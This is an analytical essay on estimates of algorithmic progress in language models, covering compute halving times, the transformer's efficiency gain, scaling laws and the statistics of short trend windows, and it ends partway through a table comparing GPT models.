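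In the first version of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimated α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. These estimates give 11.8 years for T_N, 9.2 months for T_D and 8.7 months for T_C, which is close to the published median of 8.4 months. Doubling effective compute is the same as halving the compute needed for a fixed result.

Almost all of the gain in this example comes from better use of data, but that split is unreliable. Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, estimates of a tended to be high when estimates of b were low, so only the combined rate was reasonably stable.

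The formula has many plausible versions, since progress could differ between the three test sets, affect only parameters or only data, or change the exponents α and β over time. The team tried about 90 specifications and compared them by cross-validation, fitting each to all models but one, predicting the result for the omitted model, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test set but the same exponents and rates of progress for all. It explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted results. Versions with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, explained 88% to 91%. The data can therefore barely distinguish a steady saving at every scale from one that grows with scale.

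### Eight months, with two different intervals

The main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The interval around this estimate changed between the paper's first version and the one published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval: 3.3–11.3) |
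| Several specifications pooled | 7.8 months (95% interval: 1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 2 to 22 months (90%) |

The 90% interval in the later abstract is far wider than the 95% interval in the first, although a 90% interval should be narrower when both come from the same analysis. Most of the difference arises because the first interval is for one preferred formula and assumes that formula is correct, while the later one pools many formulas and so includes uncertainty about which is right. The pooled interval in the first version was already nearly as wide as the later one. The NeurIPS version also labels the same range a 90% interval in its abstract and a 95% interval in its main text.

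The wider interval is the more honest one, and over five years it becomes enormous.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 times | about 1 billion times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | about 4,100 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | about 180 times |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | about 20 times |
| 22 months | 1.5 times | about 7 times |

A billionfold gain is absurd, because it would mean that five years after GPT-3, a developer could match it with about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a single AI chip can perform in seconds. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the fastest rates. The slow end of the range is harder to dismiss, since it is only slightly faster than Moore's law, which gives a factor of about 6 in five years.

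These results support the claim that better algorithms saved a good deal of compute from 2017 to 2022, but they don't support a particular number such as 180. The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement from 2012 to 2023, so it isn't evidence that the pace was steady within that period. A rough check for a change of pace, with cut-off dates from 2016 to 2020, was inconclusive because it had too little statistical power. Ho and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable for shorter periods and for single innovations.

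Changes in testing practice also make progress over short periods hard to judge. Ho and colleagues estimate that a typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one case, splitting words into smaller pieces lowered an LSTM's perplexity by 30% with no other design change, which would look like more than three years of progress. Many developers made this switch around the time of the first GPT, in 2018. The resulting bias is probably modest, because most models in the data used similar word lists on any given test set, and allowing for vocabulary size changed the preferred estimate only from 6.1 to 5.5 months. But Ho and colleagues also calculate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer inputs was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether longer inputs count as better algorithms is partly a matter of definition.

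### The 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings over the 108 months from 2014 to 2023, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues report this figure as an extrapolation, and say that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

Observing the gain from better algorithms directly would require training a 2014 design with thousands of times more compute than anyone used for language models then, or training a 2023 design with very little compute and finding that it matched a 2014 model. Researchers had little reason to do either, so the formula has to estimate the gain by comparing small old models with large new ones.

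The team also made a simpler comparison, looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. At these rates, the required compute would fall by factors of 35 and 12 over five years, well below 180. Few models qualify for such comparisons, and the result depends on the performance level chosen. In the first version, the halving time for matching GPT-2 was only 5.9 months.

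Experiments on small models also found gains far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They could account for a gain of less than 10-fold, and other innovations reported in the literature added less than another factor of 10. The savings also overlapped, so the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold over an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. They attribute most of the remaining gap to innovations whose benefit depends on scale, above all the transformer. If they are right, a developer with a small budget never had access to most of the 22,000-fold gain.

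### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

When compute and algorithms improve together, the credit each receives depends on which is counted first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 50, better algorithms alone to 80, and both together to 35. If compute is counted first, it gets credit for 50 points of the improvement and algorithms get 15. If algorithms are counted first, they get 20 and compute gets 45. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each one's credit over all possible orders, which here gives compute 47.5 points (73%) and algorithms 17.5 (27%).

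Ho and colleagues applied this method to the perplexities that their preferred formula predicts for pairs of models. The table omits gains from using parameters more efficiently, which were almost always zero.

| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | More efficient use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
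| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the analysis, 60–95% of the gains came from compute and data and 5–40% from algorithms. These ranges mainly reflect differences between pairs of models, so they are not margins of error.

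The table is weaker evidence about particular models than it seems, because the preferred formula includes each model's size, data and date but nothing about its design. Whatever developers changed between two models, the formula attributes to algorithms the average progress for the years between them. For example, the step from the LSTM to the transformer was one of the largest design changes in the field's history, yet the formula attributes only 18% of the improvement to algorithms, because the two models are about two years apart and the later one is much larger. The broader finding, that most of the improvement after 2018 came from scale, is more believable because compute grew so much in those years.

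### Differences between developers

Newer models tend to use more compute, so the effects of compute and publication date are hard to separate. More data would reduce this problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes another that would remain even with unlimited data. The formula treats all models from the same date as equally well designed, but some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

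Ignoring parameters and the floor E, Whitfill writes the true relationship as

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The term ε, which researchers can't observe, is the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than average for their date. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes part of the methods' benefit to the data and overestimates β. Since the rate of progress is b / β, this underestimates progress. If developers with better methods use less data because they can outperform competitors without it, the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress.

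Whitfill simulated both cases with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues. When the true rate was 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% if the correlation between ε and the logarithm of data was 0.5, and 93% if it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers differ.

He also gives a rough argument that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put β at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If b is correct and only β is wrong, the published rate is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the gain over five years would be less than twofold.

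That correction is probably much too large. In the experiments, β describes only the loss above the floor E, but Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor. According to the Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor but less than 4% of the total loss, so an exponent fitted to the total has to be much smaller. Leaving out the floor would also shrink b, so the ratio b / β might hardly change. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents when they added a floor, but their data is too poor to estimate the floor well. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two results could differ for many other reasons. His general objection is still valid and applies to almost every estimate based on published models.

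MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 that separates progress shared by the whole field from the lasting advantages of particular companies. Such a study can correct for a developer that is always ahead, but not for one whose methods improve at the same time as it decides to train a larger model.

### An estimate from stitched benchmarks

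*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes another route around the problem. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k · ln F + q,

where q stands for the quality of the methods. The researchers first estimated k within families of models that share the same training recipe, so that differences in method could not distort it. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

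The result depends heavily on k. The first two LLaMA families give savings of about five and four times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20, and the researchers could not explain why it differed. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers also assume that k is the same for all methods, which rules out scale-dependent innovations. Like the scale itself, the estimate provides little information about the years up to 2022.

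### How much of the progress was better data

Researchers usually count better training data as part of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues can't separate the effects of data and model design, because a model that learns more from each token may have a better design or simply better text. Patel and Han separate them in an experiment reported in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models using combinations of published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2's, and public text collections from the same years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

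At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. If the two were independent, their combined gain would be about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, they found a gain of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. The two kinds of improvement therefore overlap, so the separate figures don't show exactly how much each contributed to the total.

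The experiment is good evidence that data mattered, but weaker evidence that it was the main factor for large models. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han note that small models benefit more from careful filtering, and that much work on model design aims to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. The result may also depend on the benchmarks, since text chosen for its educational value may raise scores on school-like questions without lowering perplexity on Wikipedia, the measure Ho and colleagues used.

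The finding also applies mostly to the years after 2020. The Pile, released that year, did worse in the experiment than OpenWebText from 2019, so most of the twelvefold gain must have come from later collections. The Pile may have done worse because its patents, code and scientific papers help little with these benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, accepts much of this criticism. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including improvements made after the initial training on text. He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could explain this. At that rate, GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, although their designs are fairly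 similar. He suggests that better data and scale-dependent innovations explain most of the difference, but is not sure that either can account for the numbers.

Converting the main estimates to the same five-year unit shows how much depends on the method.

| Estimate | Years covered | Gain per year | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, retrained image models | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 13 times |
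| Dwarkesh Podcast, retrained small language models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 10 times |
| Ho and colleagues, matched language models | 2019–2023 | 1.7–2.0 times | 12–35 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted formula | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly 2023–2025 | 6 times | 7,800 times |

Estimates that compare models with similar performance are all between 10-fold and 35-fold, while those that rely on a fitted relationship between compute and performance are much higher. A roughly tenfold gain from 2017 to 2022 is therefore fairly well supported. The gain could be several hundredfold, but that depends on how well the fitted formulas describe large models, on which few experiments have been run.

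### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

One innovation from this period, a revised rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, can save little compute in a small training run and much more in a large one. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that implied developers should spend most of any additional compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes Kaplan's error to using small models, leaving out the parameters in word-embedding tables, and fixing a warm-up period that was too long for small models.

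GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, close to Kaplan's advice, and Chinchilla had 20. The Chinchilla formula gives GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, a loss of about 2.00. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss. It would need 1.2 × 10²³ operations instead of 3.15 × 10²³, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.6 without changing the network's design.

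Published estimates of the gain from the Chinchilla law vary. The first version of the paper by Ho and colleagues put it at 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The NeurIPS version lowered these figures to 1.25 and 1.6. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3.7 times at the compute levels of 2023. Epoch AI's statement that the law was worth 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress fits the first version, because if the compute needed halves every eight months, gains of 2 and 4 times take 8 and 16 months. The revised figures imply only about two to five months.

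All these estimates assume that developers followed Kaplan's scaling law before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards, which is uncertain for many models. In all of them, the gain from switching grows with compute. The two laws lead to similar models at the small scales Kaplan studied and diverge at larger ones, so an experiment at those small scales would have shown almost no benefit from switching.

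## How much of the advance came from the transformer

The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling made better use of the transformer, which already existed. Published estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer itself range from about 7 to 352, partly because they compare the transformer with different architectures and partly because the gain may depend on the size of the training run.

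### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with the leading translation systems of the time. GNMT, which Google had introduced a year earlier, was recurrent. ConvS2S was convolutional, meaning each layer combines each word with its near neighbours, processing all positions in parallel. MoE used a mixture of experts, a set of sub-networks, and sent each word through only a few of them. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

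| System | German, BLEU | Operations | French, BLEU | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

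On German, the smaller transformer beat ConvS2S with about a third of the compute, and beat the ConvS2S ensemble with 1/23 of the compute. On French, it lost to every rival in the table. The larger transformer beat every rival on both languages, and on French it used a fifth of MoE's compute and a fiftieth of the ensemble's. The same results can therefore support a threefold or a fiftyfold gain in compute efficiency, depending on which models and language are compared.

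The high figures come from the ensemble. It used eight times as much compute as a single ConvS2S model, which suggests that it combined eight copies, and it raised the score by only 1.2 points on German and 0.8 on French. One larger model would probably have made better use of that compute.

These compute figures are rough. The estimate of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations assumes eight chips running at peak speed for three and a half days, and is about three times what a layer-by-layer count gives. Ratios between systems are more reliable if all the estimates have the same bias. But recurrent networks tend to leave chips idle, so part of the transformer's apparent reduction in compute may come from keeping chips busier, not from using fewer operations.

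### Estimates from translation

Hernandez and Brown calculated two gains for English-to-French translation. They learned from the transformer's developers that the smaller model had matched Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014, after about 20% of its training. Seq2Seq had used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the gain was

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

The same calculation for GNMT, with 68% of the larger model's training, gives only a 9-fold gain. That is much closer to the transformer's own contribution, because the 61-fold gain covers three years in which other researchers also improved translation, for instance by adding attention to recurrent networks.

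*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 20- to 50-fold. The researchers trained small language models to test other innovations, but took this estimate from the 2017 results. They got the lower figure by dividing 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ used to train the smaller transformer. They describe the first number as the training compute of the best English-to-French rival, but it is the ensemble's compute for English-to-German. On English-to-French, the smaller transformer scored three points below that ensemble. They got the higher figure by comparing the larger transformer with the ensemble on English-to-French.

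Replacing the ensemble with the single ConvS2S model lowers the two gains to 2.9 and 6.5. These figures are somewhat too low, because the transformer also scored 2.1 and 1.3 points higher in those comparisons. For translation in 2017, a gain of roughly 5 to 10 over the best existing designs is better supported than one of 20 to 50. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a wider range of 10 to 50.

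### A constant advantage in language modelling

Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate how much the transformer improved language models. They added a factor to their formula that lowers the predicted loss by a fixed percentage if the model is a transformer, then fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The estimated reduction was 4.6% (95% interval 3.0–7.0%), which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3–45.7).

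Such a small difference in loss corresponds to a sevenfold saving in compute because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. With the exponents from the paper's first version, loss is proportional to compute^(−0.025), so lowering it by 4.6% takes about 6.5 times as much compute. A small error in the estimated loss therefore produces a large error in the estimated saving.

On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold gain is about 20% of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for 2014 to 2023, or nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Their formula applies the same percentage reduction in loss to every transformer, whatever its size, so the estimated gain hardly changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's real advantage grew as training runs became larger, the formula would attribute much of that growth to the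 general yearly trend.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain grows by training three designs on the same web text. One was an LSTM based on good practice from 2017. Another was an old-style transformer, close to the original, and the last was a modern transformer with four later changes. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, separately for each design. They then subtracted an estimated loss floor of 1.9 and fitted the curve

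L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α).

| Design | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Old-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, and the LSTM improves more slowly. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the old-style transformer equal gives the ratio of the compute they need:

C(LSTM) / C(transformer) = k · C(transformer)^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ k · C(transformer)^0.33,

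where k is a constant. The gain therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the transformer's compute, and about doubles whenever that compute grows tenfold.

| Transformer's compute | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 10¹⁵ | 7.9 | experiments |
| about 3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 | fitted curves, close to the experiments |
| typical of 2017 | about 77 | extrapolation |
| 1.3 × 10²², typical of 2023 | 352 | extrapolation |

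The figure of 352 is for an old-style transformer that follows Kaplan's scaling law. Switching to the Chinchilla law multiplies it by 3.7, and later design changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with 72% of this total, because ln 352 is 72% of ln 3,360.

Without the logarithm, the transformer's share of the total would again depend on the order of counting. It would be about 10% if counted first and more than 99% if counted last. The 20% from Ho and colleagues is also a share of the logarithm, and it is lower mainly because they estimated a gain of 7.2 from the transformer instead of 352.

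### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest model in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND rule. The compute level for 2023 is about 65,000 times higher. To test how much the result depends on the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the coefficient A unchanged, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range is less informative, because changing the exponent without adjusting A also changes the predicted losses for models that the team trained.

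The LSTM may also do better than the experiments suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They left out later variants such as xLSTM, and during training their LSTM passed error signals back through at most 32 tokens. But their texts were only 128 tokens long, and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

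Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77-fold gain at 2017 compute as slightly larger than previous estimates, but earlier work supports it less than this suggests. They wrongly attribute a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, who mention the 61-fold gain in translation only as a result from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold, and 77 is well above the top of their interval. The other estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for comparison, the 20- to 50-fold gain, depends on the compute-heavy ensemble.

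The more basic claim, that the gain grows with compute, has better outside support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But they also cite work, including a 2022 study of translation, that found little difference in scaling exponents between designs. A gain that grows with compute is plausible for language models, and the small-scale experiments support it directly, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

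Revisions have changed some of these numbers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, quotes a gain of 91 at 2017 compute from an earlier version, but the latest version gives 77. MIT FutureTech's summary of an earlier version attributed 91% of the gain at 2 × 10²³ operations to the transformer and the Chinchilla law. The latest version puts their combined share at 88%, but at the 2023 compute level, which is lower.

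### Why the reference design matters

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, but use 4.1 times as much compute each time. The cube root of 4.1 is 1.6, so the gain over an LSTM grows by about 60% a year. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 63%.

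The same models can also be compared with dense transformers, which have no mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture of experts always saves half the compute, so the gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2 and the yearly rate of progress is zero.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% describes how much faster an LSTM would fall behind as training runs grow. A developer who already uses transformers gains nothing from that difference. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without a reference design, and a high rate measured against an old design doesn't mean researchers are still finding improvements.

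The figure of zero assumes a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving from mixtures of experts at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰. In both studies, the saving grew with compute. If these studies are right, measured progress would be above zero even against a dense transformer.

Forethought also uses the earlier version's figures to separate the effect of new ideas from that of growing compute. With the compute that developers actually used, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer, so efficiency at that scale would have improved very little afterwards.

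### Whether progress sped up after 2017

Ho and colleagues did a rough check for a change of pace by letting the rate of algorithmic progress differ before and after the start of a chosen year. Estimated progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017.

This is weak evidence that the transformer sped up progress. The cut-off at the start of 2017 falls more than five months before the paper that introduced the transformer. A cut-off at the start of 2018 separates the two periods better but shows only a marginal difference. With five cut-offs, one may also stand out by chance.

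The test has low statistical power, so it is equally weak evidence against an effect. Ho and colleagues also tried to measure progress among non-transformer models alone. They estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time would mean that methods were getting worse. Published results therefore don't establish whether language models would have improved as quickly without the transformer.

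### What might have happened without the transformer

All these estimates compare the transformer with its rivals as they existed at the time, but researchers would have kept improving those rivals if the transformer had not replaced them. Image recognition shows how much progress was possible without it. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain there from 2012 to 2019, all of it from convolutional networks. They attribute the gain to several ideas, including sparser connections, automated design searches and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Vaswani and colleagues also used residual connections in the transformer, so it drew on progress in other designs.

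Convolutional networks were also the closest alternative for text in 2017. One of them, ConvS2S, could process all positions of a text in parallel, like the transformer. But the number of steps it needed to connect two words grew in proportion to the distance between them, while attention connects any two words in a single step. ByteNet, another convolutional network, reduced this growth to the logarithm of the distance but scored lower than ConvS2S on English-to-German translation.

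Recurrent designs have also changed since then. Newer ones, such as xLSTM and state-space models, use different calculations from the 2017 LSTM, and some developers combine recurrent and attention layers in one model. Gundlach and colleagues tested none of these designs, so their 352-fold gain doesn't estimate how far a modern recurrent network would fall behind.

Someone else might have invented the transformer a little later, since Vaswani and colleagues cite a few earlier systems that used attention without a recurrent network. Forethought argues that growing compute would have made the discovery hard to miss. If the transformer's advantage is 1,000-fold at the scale of 2026, even a badly built version with only a tenth of that advantage would easily beat an LSTM.

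Suppose rival designs had stopped improving in 2017, but compute had still grown fivefold a year, the rate for frontier language models since 2020. Making up for the missing transformer would then have taken roughly the time shown below.

| Gain from the transformer | Years of compute growth needed to replace it |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 77 | 2.7 |
| 352 | 3.6 |

These delays are too long if other designs would have improved without the transformer, which seems likely. They are too short if compute would have grown more slowly. It might have, because LSTMs process text one step at a time, which makes it much harder to train one on thousands of chips. Investors might also have paid for fewer large training runs if the results had been worse. Counts of operations leave out both effects. A delay of one to four years is therefore only a reasonable guess.

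### One invention and the case against a trend

A sceptic could use the 72% figure to argue that the years 2017 to 2022 show no trend. On this view, most of the algorithmic progress in those years was a single step that came from one invention. Inventions of that size are rare, and nobody can plan when the next one will come, so the progress of those years gives no reason to expect similar gains later.

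One reply is that the transformer was one invention among many. The 20% share from Ho and colleagues supports this, and so does image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months without the transformer. The evidence is less favourable for improvements to the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues tested four later changes and expected a combined gain of 3.55 from their separate effects, but measured only 1.33.

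Sanderson and colleagues tested three other improvements together on small versions of GPT-2. The combined gain was 3.5 for a model with about 50 million parameters and 1.8 for one with about 110 million. They classify these improvements as independent of compute, even though the gain roughly halved. Two small models are not enough to show a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that gains on small models carry over to large ones.

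Another reply is that the transformer made scaling more effective. If it improves faster with compute than earlier designs did, this one invention can produce gains for years, as long as developers keep increasing compute. The trend over the period would then be real, but it would depend on compute growth rather than a steady supply of ideas. Once compute stops growing, progress should slow sharply if it comes mainly from scaling one invention, but continue for some time if many separate inventions drive it.

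### What other technologies suggest

The sceptic's argument assumes that a major invention produces one jump and then leaves the old trend in place. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected historical cases that test this assumption. It measures a jump by how many years sooner a level was reached than it would have been on the earlier trend. If a record had grown by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the earlier trend would have taken 100 years to produce the same rise, so the jump would be 95 years.

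AI Impacts examined 38 trends that seemed likely to contain sudden jumps. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, caused jumps of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend. AlexNet caused no ten-year jump in image recognition, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no ten-year jump either. Because AI Impacts chose trends likely to contain jumps, its results give at best an upper limit on how common they are.

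By most of the estimates, the transformer was not a ten-year jump in training efficiency. If the compute needed was halving every eight months, a 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress, and a 77-fold gain about four. But the eight-month rate includes the transformer's own effect, so earlier progress may have been slower. At the 16-month halving time found in image recognition, a 77-fold gain equals 8.4 years. The 352-fold gain would exceed ten years at that rate, but it built up between 2017 and 2023 as compute grew, so it was not a sudden jump.

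In several of the historical cases, an invention changed the speed of later progress. The highest temperature at which a material was known to conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of a new ceramic superconductor in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concludes from the superconductor case that a new technology may change the rate of progress more than it causes a sudden jump.

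Other bursts of progress have ended. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, with five successive pyramids, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. An invention can therefore start a lasting trend or a short burst, and the first few years may look the same in both cases.

Progress after the transformer's introduction looks more like a change of rate than a single jump. BERT, GPT-3 and Chinchilla appeared over the next five years, and most of their gains came from more compute and data. Since 2022, developers have kept the transformer and added mixtures of experts, better training data and long chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone improved models as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have. These later gains are strong evidence against a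 one-time gain in 2017 and fit both replies to the sceptic, but they don't rule out a slowdown if compute stops growing.

The transformer is good evidence that one design change can save a large amount of compute, and perhaps raise the return on further compute for years, but it is very poor evidence of how often such inventions occur. If they arrive at random with a constant average rate, one in six years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates from almost one a year to one every 240 years. Even this range assumes that someone chose the six years without knowing what happened in them. A period that starts in 2017 because the transformer appeared that year would contain a major invention even if such inventions came only once a century.

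## Telling a trend from a short run of data

A short series can mislead even if its dates are picked at random rather than set to start with a famous invention, because a few years contain only a few record-setting models and each model's score is uncertain. A simple formula shows roughly how large a difference in speed must be for such data to reveal it.

### How window length affects precision

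Suppose someone fits a straight line to the scores of several models with release dates tᵢ. If the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ and their errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average release date. About 95% of the time, the estimated slope is within two standard errors of the true one. Models far from the average date contribute most to the sum, so those at the start and end of the series largely determine the slope.

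The table assumes a scatter of 3 points and evenly spaced releases.

| Window | Releases | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 | 6.0 points a year |
| 18 months | 8 | 2.2 points a year |
| 3 years | 16 | 0.8 points a year |
| 5 years | 27 | 0.4 points a year |

If capability rises by 8 points a year, an estimate of that rate from 18 months of data could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 12, while one from five years of data would usually fall between 7 and 9.

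For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the trend's estimated slope is roughly 3.5σ / (T√n), where σ is the standard deviation of scores around the trend line, T is the length of the window and n is the number of models. Doubling the number of models within the same window reduces the error by about 30%, while spreading the same number over twice the time halves it. A longer window usually helps in both ways because it also contains more models.

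Changes in speed are harder to measure than speed. The difference between the slopes of two 18-month periods has a standard error of about 3 points a year, so growth would have to rise from 8 to about 14 points a year for the change to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Real records contain less information than these figures suggest, because their errors are not independent. Each record has to beat the last, so one luckily high score can hide real progress in later models. The highest of many uncertain scores also tends to be too high, so progress can seem to speed up just because developers release more models. Consecutive records also often come from closely related models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI set ten of the 13 records among reasoning models. Two of those ten came from o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which are stronger versions of models that had set the record about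 two months earlier.

If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, n models count as only about n × (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) independent ones, by a common approximation. The 27 models in the table would then count as nine, and the five-year error would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 points a year.

### Endpoints and overlapping periods

People often compare two well-known models instead of fitting a line, and the result depends heavily on which two they choose. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 126.2, GPT-4o (May 2024) 128.8, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) 137.6 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.0.

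| Models compared | Months apart | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 | 2.6 | 2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 24 | 11.4 | 6 |
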